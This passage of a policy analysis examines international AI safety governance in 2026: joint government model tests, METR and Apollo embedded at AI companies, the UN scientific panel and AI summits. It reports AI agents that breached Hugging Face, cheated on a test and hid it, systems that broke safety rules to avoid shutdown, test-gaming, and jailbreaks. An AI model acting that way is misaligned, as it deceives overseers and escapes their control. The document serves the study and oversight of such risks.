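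The last row matters most for international cooperation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report published in November 2026, illustrates this. It came from a group convened by the World Internet Conference, a body based in China, and led by Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors included the non-profits AI Safety Connect (which had shared the New Delhi event with IASEAI) and SaferAI, as well as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. CAISSI's staff could hardly have joined them, because their mandate refers to "adversary" systems.

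The group used public information to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks. Most did relatively well on setting up institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report recommends that countries coordinate their safety evaluations so that they can compare and review each other's evidence. But it leaves out military AI and says it does not speak for any institution or country. It is encouraging that Chinese companies helped to write a call for shared evaluations, but the call does not bind the Chinese government.

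Testing a rival country's models is easier than holding talks with it when the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). NIST has evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. METR assessed DeepSeek's V3 and R1 in early 2025, and DeepSeek and Qwen models that June. Neither organisation needed Chinese permission, and METR worked without the companies' involvement. Chinese readers may find METR's results easier to accept than NIST's, since METR has no instruction to promote American technology. However, such testing does not build a relationship with the developers or cover models they keep private.

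### The institute network and a joint test

Governments agreed to link their institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The participants were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya later agreed to join and is the only African member. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. A name about measurement probably makes it easier for an American administration that dislikes regulation to stay involved.

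The clearest example of institutes working together is from 2024, before the renamings, when the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation by US, UK AI Safety Institutes* describes the results. The test was their first joint evaluation and the first evaluation of any kind that the American institute had produced. They tested the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and compared it with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They also tried jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give answers its developer has tried to prevent.

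The model did worse than human experts on biology questions, although it sometimes did better with bioinformatics tools. It completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts but only 36% of those at apprentice level. It beat the reference models at improving the quality and speed of another AI model. The jailbreaks drew out answers that the safeguards should have blocked.

The reference models and graded tasks make these numbers useful. A score of 90% on its own could mean that the model was dangerous or that the test was easy, but the fall to 36% at the next level shows roughly where the model's abilities ran out. If every institute used the same tasks, a government could rely on a foreign result instead of repeating the work. The institutes had not reached that point. In this case, two close allies had tested one American model with its developer's consent.

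In a wider exercise that followed in July 2025, members of the network tested AI agents, particularly whether they leaked sensitive information and how they behaved in cybersecurity tasks. They did this largely to learn what goes wrong in such tests. An agent takes many steps to finish a task, so testers have to agree on how to judge both the steps and the result.

### Following one model through both kinds of test

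Government institutes and an independent organisation both left a public record of testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. Anthropic gave the two institutes early access to the upgraded version and released it in October 2024. The institutes published their findings in November, after the public already had the model, although Anthropic could have acted on anything they told it privately. Neither institute had the power to delay the release.

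METR worked on the same family of models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an assessment of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 October 2024 and another, covering Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, on 31 January 2025. Anthropic cooperated with both. In the winter of 2024, the government testers and METR were in much the same position, because they could test a model when its developer let them and they published what they found.

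METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, again done with Anthropic's cooperation, is dated 22 September 2026. By then the American centre had received its order to stop publishing model assessments, so if its staff tested Opus 5.5, only the government has the results.

Over the same two years, independent evaluators gained much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four participating companies also let METR read their internal models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

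METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written about itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR tries to tell readers where its conclusions depend on this private evidence, which they cannot check.

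### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow progress and proposed, as a first step, embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access inside an AI company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Later that month leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with "independent auditors", as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it did not specify how the audits should work.

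Outsiders had tested models for years before the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions since GPT-4. That autumn, evaluators could begin to examine the company as well as the model.

Anthropic went furthest, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. It encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. The six work separately from the rest of METR, and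 even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026) explains that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided that it does not reveal the contents. An objection from METR would give readers reason to be suspicious of the redaction.

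Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. Anthropic has three tiers of access, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents breached in July.

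Anthropic says that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes spotting when a test has failed, for example because the model was pretending to share its developer's aims. Anthropic defines independence as owning no stake in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, may have trouble meeting that condition. Anthropic named Faculty as an embedded evaluator in September, but Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

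Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot dismiss them, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. If METR's staff find something alarming, they can only try to persuade Anthropic or tell the public.

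OpenAI's arrangements, which it signed on 16 November, are more limited. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for four assessors:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
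- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and both sides intend a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
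- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes the same fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused. Apollo may therefore be unable to report a problem that an employee describes if there is no written record of it.

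Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is probably the most serious gap for any government that wants to rely on the accord, because an auditor would need to check whether those commitments are kept.

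### Who controls the findings?

In September 2026 a group of evaluators published a letter setting out their minimum conditions for this work. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR also called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

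The companies' public statements were already close to the first demand. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic's position had reportedly softened by 8 October. The letter may have helped, but Amodei had made his promise before the talks, and Reuters was also asking questions. By Betsill and Corell's standard, the letter's influence on the final terms is unproven.

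Both companies say they need some control because evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The worry is reasonable, but evaluators can need the information a company most wants to keep secret in order to judge a risk. The ban would also make it harder to compare the companies.

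The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a good test of how much control a company has in practice. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. In a September letter citing The New York Times, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of dictating the terms of the audit and supplying data on only one week of the agents' activity.

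METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. OpenAI redacted non-public information. The two organisations also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They said that when drafting and redacting, they considered the risk that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Because they were concerned about whether the next company would let them in, OpenAI did not need a veto to affect the report.

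Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The letter's demand for protection from retaliation addresses this, and is the one demand that neither company's published terms clearly meet. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report. According to Mowshowitz, the stated grounds concerned inappropriate sharing of information with outside collaborators. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give OpenAI's remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they tell the next evaluator.

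A law could strengthen the position of independent evaluators. In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act would have outside experts judge whether AI companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that it would also create a market for independent verification, with its own engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. A larger market would make each evaluator less dependent on a single company's goodwill. It might also create the same conflict of interest as in accounting, where companies pay their own auditors, unless the law had someone else choose or pay the evaluator.

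## Do shared scientific assessments bring governments closer together?

Most governments have no team that can test a frontier model, and few would rely on a rival government's tests. A shared scientific assessment gives them another source of information. Experts from many countries review the published evidence and write one account of what AI can do, what harm it may cause and how well safeguards work. Governments can accept that account and still disagree about policy.

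Shared scientific assessments might bring governments closer together when their disputes over policy come from disagreements about facts. For example, a government might oppose safety tests because it doubts that a model could help anyone make a biological weapon. If scientists it trusts conclude that a model could, it has a reason to reconsider. Even strong evidence would not give that reason to a government that opposes the tests because it wants its own companies to beat their competitors.

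### When experts change what governments do

The best-known theory of how scientists influence diplomacy comes from the American political scientist Peter Haas, who set it out in the journal *International Organization* in 1992. It concerns what he called epistemic communities, groups of experts from several countries whom governments consult about a problem. Members hold similar values, agree on what causes the problem and judge evidence by the same standards. They also want governments to adopt particular policies, so Haas did not consider them neutral.

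His main example was pollution in the Mediterranean. In 1975 the coastal states, several of them hostile to one another, agreed on a joint plan to clean up the sea. Algeria's government had suspected that pollution controls would hold back its industry, but it became more supportive after marine scientists gained positions in its administration.

Haas expected experts to matter most when officials are unsure what is happening or where their country's interest lies, often because a crisis has upset their assumptions. The experts also have to agree with one another, and some need lasting posts in government, because ministers can easily drop outside advice once the crisis has passed.

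AI partly fits the theory, because the technology is hard for officials to understand and the Hugging Face breach was a shock. But experts' position inside governments varies widely. Britain employs a large team of them at its AI Security Institute, while the American testing centre lost a new director within days.

Critics of the theory point out that governments may consult experts who already agree with them. The most convincing evidence of expert influence would therefore be a case in which a government changed its position after experts reached a conclusion it did not want.

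### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 asked for the first of these assessments, the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, before the Seoul summit; the first full edition in January 2025, before the Paris summit; and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Two shorter updates came out between the full editions. The first, in October 2025, dealt with models that reason step by step before answering.

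According to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people wrote the text. Specialists commented on early drafts, and the writers then sent a combined draft to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, nominated the panel's members. These nominees could give technical feedback, but the writers decided what to do with it, and no government could delete any of the text.

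Nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat worked for Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other five worked at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The Crown owns the copyright. British ministers could make the next edition much harder to produce by withdrawing their staff, though they could not rewrite the findings.

Independent organisations did much of the work. The writers included people from Apollo Research, Epoch AI, SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Beijing-based Concordia AI. Stuart Russell was one of the senior advisers. About 30 civil society organisations reviewed the draft, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the African Centre for Technology Studies. SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI supplied both writers and reviewers, which is understandable in a small field but makes the review less of an outside check.

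An organisation without a seat at a summit can reach officials directly if its staff help to write a shared scientific assessment that ministers receive before the meeting. The staff do not have to persuade a delegation first.

After consulting widely, Bengio's team narrowed the second edition to risks that arise from the most capable systems and left out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The team wanted the report to complement the UN's new scientific panel. The narrower scope also moved the report towards safety and away from the concerns of many ethics organisations.

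The United States declined to back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, although its Commerce Department had been named on the first and American officials had commented on drafts of the second. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed the decision. American officials did not explain whether they disliked the content or were just withdrawing from another international project, as they had from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

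### The UN's scientific panel

States have more say over who sits on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote in August 2025. It required the secretary-general to hold an open call and recommend 40 experts, giving "due consideration" to names put forward by states. No more than two experts could share a nationality or an employer. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so.

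More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to the Inquirer, and three UN bodies reviewed them. The agreement reached in August did not last until the panel was appointed. In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote, and the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, who the Ukrainian delegate said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the debate.

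The members come from 37 countries and include two Americans and two Chinese. They serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who spoke at IASEAI's first conference.

The panel first met in March and had to report by July. Bengio told a General Assembly session that members met this deadline by splitting into seven working groups on subjects from AI science to human rights (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. They met in person once, in Madrid. Ressa told the delegates that members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national differences on most issues, and that these differences had not been the hardest part.

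The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The panel wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some systems had broken safety rules in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

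Some questions the panel could not answer matter just as much to negotiators. It counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, but found little evidence about whether they work, so a government could accept the whole report and still not know which rule to propose. The panel was also unsure how far AI raises the risk that someone will deliberately start a pandemic.

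The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, is about the Hugging Face breach. Its main argument, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, is that developers can often fix mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge or skill by making the system more capable. But if a system is pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend, more capability makes the problem worse, because the system gets better at reaching that goal. OpenAI's agents had this second problem, since they set out to cheat on a test and then tried to hide it.

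The brief's finding on safeguards was based partly on poor basic cybersecurity, which companies know how to improve. But current training methods can also produce agents that knowingly break safety rules and hide it, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not know whether today's safeguards would hold against agents that can understand them and plan around them. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), put this more bluntly, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

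The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, according to the UN's summary, the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel made no recommendations and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It did argue for cooperation, because no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

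The panel took the facts of the breach from the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. Although it had 40 experts and a UN mandate, it still depended on what one company had let METR, a non-profit, see.

### Independence from states

Diplomats often compare such bodies to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which is much less independent of states. Its member governments nominate authors, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, although the authors can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. In 2014 governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from one summary. No government can remove material from the UN AI panel's reports, and the panel's findings do not need the UN's approval.

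A government that has approved every line of a climate panel summary will find it awkward to deny the findings later, but approval does not guarantee support. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the panel's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

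Line-by-line approval would also be far too slow for AI, since the IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a cycle of reports. Bengio's two groups can publish within months and write things that governments dislike. The drawback is that any government can treat the result as somebody else's opinion.

The UN panel is less clearly independent of the UN itself. The UN's digital office coordinates its secretariat, although the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. The panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, but the July report comes close to recommending a bigger role for the UN by calling a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between states, developers and scientists.

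The panel's independence from industry has also been questioned. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. A brief that accuses OpenAI of neglecting basic security does not appear to favour OpenAI's investors, but governments that want to ignore the panel can now cite the alleged ties as a reason.

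### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on what to study. In April 2025 Singapore's government brought together more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Staff from leading American companies took part alongside Chinese academics. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which was published that May and builds on the first International AI Safety Report.

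The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities divides safety research into three areas: how to build trustworthy systems, how to assess their risks, and how to monitor and intervene in systems already in use. If one area fails, another may still prevent harm. The paper also identifies work that competitors would want to share. Sharing a method for detecting a dangerous capability, for example, protects a rival's citizens without making the rival's models better.

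The document committed nobody to fund or carry out this research. Its priorities match some later work, such as the institute network's July 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore. However, the network had been running joint tests since November 2024, so it would probably have done this one anyway. The consensus is better evidence that Chinese and American scientists can agree on a research agenda than that their governments will fund it.

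### Do the reports lag behind or overstate agreement?

An annual report on AI is partly out of date by the time officials read it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The UN panel cited METR research showing that the length of such tasks was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the task length given in one edition will have grown three- to eightfold by the time the next edition appears a year later.

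Both groups accept the problem and have tried to publish more often. The UN panel released its brief on the Hugging Face breach two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but only by issuing the brief unedited.

Both also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that do not work, while those that wait for proof may act too late. This is a fair argument against waiting for certainty, but it leaves open how much evidence a government needs before acting.

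A report's warnings can remain useful after its figures are out of date. The February report noted that models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use, and that they exploited loopholes in evaluations. OpenAI's agents cheated on their test within months. A government that had read the report could have asked OpenAI how it was preventing such cheating, even if the half-hour figure was outdated by then.

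It is harder to judge whether the reports overstate agreement. The second International AI Safety Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it. The UN panel's members affirm only broad agreement with their findings. Ressa argued that consensus makes such a report too mild. She told the General Assembly that it would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She later said that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

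Her argument applies to members who were more worried than the text suggests. But she said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", so members who were less worried will have compromised too. Readers cannot tell how many members were in each group.

The choice of experts also matters. The International AI Safety Report's writers and senior advisers do not include Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and has ridiculed the idea that AI threatens human existence. But the report is not just the work of people who expect a catastrophe. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, both took part.

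Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a report for the World Internet Conference whose writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions. Like Bengio's report, it lists loss of control and deception by AI systems among the possible catastrophes. The group wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and set thresholds in advance. However, they thought the conditions that might trigger such catastrophes were poorly understood, and considered crime, false information and failures in critical systems more pressing. Some contributors had also worked on Bengio's report, so the two are not fully independent. Together, the reports suggest that Chinese and Western experts largely agree on what could go wrong but agree less on how urgent it is.

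### What governments have done with the findings

The assessments have gained attention. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used the July report to tell governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, relayed the September brief almost without comment, including its suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. But the brief was about an American company's failure, so the Chinese government lost nothing by publicising it.

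Some wording has also spread between assessments. The phrase "evidence dilemma" appeared in the first International AI Safety Report and then in the UN panel's report. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and co-chaired the UN panel, and two other panel members had advised him on the report's 2026 edition, so they probably brought the phrase with them. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, the idea behind the safeguards scheme that METR had prototyped. A non-profit's concept thus reached a text signed by a minister, though ministers normally praise a report when they write its foreword.

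The two ministers who wrote forewords drew different lessons from the same evidence. Britain's Kanishka Narayan wrote about trust, adoption and growth. India's Vaishnaw linked safety to fair access to computing power and data for his country and the Global South. Each could endorse the facts without giving up his own priorities, as a shared assessment is meant to allow. For the same reason, an endorsement is weak evidence of what a government will do.

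China has supported both projects while steering them towards its own interests. At the vote on the UN panel, its delegate asked for capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) to be a "core issue". The state newspaper China Daily emphasised that the International AI Safety Report had highlighted China's own safety framework and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

The United States moved away from the assessments while the evidence in them grew. The first edition, which carried the Commerce Department's name, came out in January 2025, days after Donald Trump took office. In March the department's standards agency, NIST, told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* A year later the United States refused to back the second edition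 and voted against the UN panel. The change of president explains this shift much better than the content of the assessments does.

American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, complained that its selection had not been transparent, and said they would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel had not yet published any science for them to dispute. Better evidence cannot resolve these objections. The diplomats seemed quite sure what they wanted, whereas Haas's theory assumes officials who are unsure.

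Other governments have also put less emphasis on safety while the reports were coming out. Lawfare found that the G7 group of rich democracies had shifted its language from safety towards prosperity. The panel's July report informed a Geneva meeting open to all 193 UN members, yet Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described the two leading powers as moving further apart that summer.

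No government has clearly changed its position because of either assessment so far. Both are new, and the September brief has had less than three months to take effect. The states that created the UN panel also barred it from considering military AI, so even with more time it cannot assess the uses that rival governments have most reason to fear from each other.

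## Who gets a seat at AI summits and the United Nations?

Most independent organisations do not help write shared assessments, so they can reach ministers only if the host invites them. Since 2023 hosts have let in many more outsiders, but there is little sign that hosts have let them help draft the official texts.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain kept the first summit small, bringing government representatives, company leaders such as Sam Altman, and a limited number of academics and civil society groups to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, so they must have agreed on its wording before most of the other guests had spoken. In the declaration, they promised to identify safety risks of shared concern and develop their own policies in response, but accepted no binding duties.

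Some of the civil society guests objected in a joint statement, AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues*. They asked governments to start by enforcing existing laws against the harms AI was already causing, for example in welfare decisions and the management of workers. They also wanted new laws to require independent testing and establish who is liable when something goes wrong. The declaration committed no government to either. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but also the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, so the objections came from both the ethics and safety camps. The signatories admitted that they could not speak for everyone AI affects, since Britain had invited only "a small subset" of the groups working on the subject.

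At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, signed voluntary commitments to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable without further safeguards. METR, a non-profit, had already prototyped a very similar scheme, so its idea reached a summit document that no non-profit signed. Anthropic had adopted its own version in 2023, and the idea probably reached the summit through companies' existing policies rather than through anyone's seat there.

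France put company leaders alongside heads of government at the Paris summit in February 2025 and has continued to do so since, according to Brookings. Safety groups such as IASEAI met separately. The governments' statement opened with the public interest and the digital divide, themes closer to the Bletchley objectors' concerns than to IASEAI's. But France and India, which co-chaired the summit, had their own reasons to favour those subjects.

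India's summit in February 2026 treated safety as one theme among several, and the governments' declaration, again voluntary, dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI. The Global Network Initiative helps to run a civil society coalition that promotes wider participation in AI governance. The coalition used the summit to prepare proposals for a new UN forum.

The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that Swiss foreign ministry and UNESCO officials have said organisers must plan outside participation from the start. A better test of that promise than the number of invitations would be whether the Swiss show outside groups a draft of the declaration while governments can still change it.

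### Meeting ministers beside the summit

Organisations that cannot join the official talks can still meet ministers in the host city. AI Safety Connect specialises in this. It holds events at each AI summit and during the UN General Assembly because its founder, Nicolas Miailhe, thinks safety discussions need to happen at least every six months. It started in Paris in 2025 and planned its fourth meeting for New York in September 2026.

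In New Delhi, AI Safety Connect held a day of panels and demonstrations, with an address by the Dutch prime minister. It also held a closed workshop and private discussions with senior industry figures. Its panel with IASEAI came later that week. According to Digital Watch, the moderator, former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe, asked whether governments should set up an international centre for responding to AI incidents. Mathias Cormann of the OECD thought coordinated incident reporting was the most important thing to build now and might grow into such a centre. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards are not put into practice in countries with no agency to enforce them.

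Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for international reporting of serious incidents. AI Safety Connect could hardly claim the credit, because Amodei had plenty of other reasons to ask. The OECD already had a reporting system for companies, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime. Side meetings clearly do provide access, and organisations give up much less for it than a government would demand in concessions for a place in its delegation.

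### How the UN Global Dialogue works

The UN offers a more formal way to take part. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as its scientific panel. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN says more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of over 1,000 other organisations.

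Outsiders could contribute well before the meeting. Organisers held regional, thematic and online consultations and received 1,532 written submissions by the end of April. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, also invited people to help lead the discussions. They received 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations, according to a letter published by the United Nations (2026). A government and a representative from outside government led the discussion on each of the four themes: AI's opportunities and social effects, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights.

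Speaking time was harder to get. In March Tim Davies addressed a consultation on behalf of a network that studies public participation in AI, using a slot that a University of Sheffield researcher shared with him (Davies, 2026, *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). UNESCO's consultation in Paris the following month was by invitation only, according to IRCAI (2026), a research centre that took part. More than 40 organisations, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19, wrote to the co-chairs asking for clearer rules on taking part, more openness about how their contributions would affect the outcome, and practical help for people from under-represented regions (CADE, *Civil society groups call for stronger participation in UN AI governance dialogue*).

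According to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, non-governmental bodies needed accreditation to attend the meeting, and nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. Those admitted could speak in the thematic discussions, at 59 side events or in a plenary session on the second day. Raman Jit Singh Chima, programme director of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of 73 member organisations, gave one of the keynotes there. In the text published by APC (2026), he told delegates he felt "a bit uneasy" and said that institutions had not yet got internet governance right and were now under pressure to leap ahead to AI.

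These were real speaking rights, and more generous than those at the summits. They were also easier to grant because the Dialogue does not negotiate anything. Each session ends with the co-chairs' own summary, so governments had no draft treaty or declaration that other participants could influence.

In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions asked the co-chairs to use the summary to call for red lines, meaning AI capabilities or uses that states agree to prohibit. Their examples included biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and systems that substantially increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also wanted a precautionary approach to developing AI.

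The co-chairs identified four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the persistent divides between countries, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for cooperation that includes groups outside government. None of the four mentions red lines or precaution. The resolution that set up the Dialogue had already named human rights as a theme, so the coalitions cannot show that they put human rights on the list.

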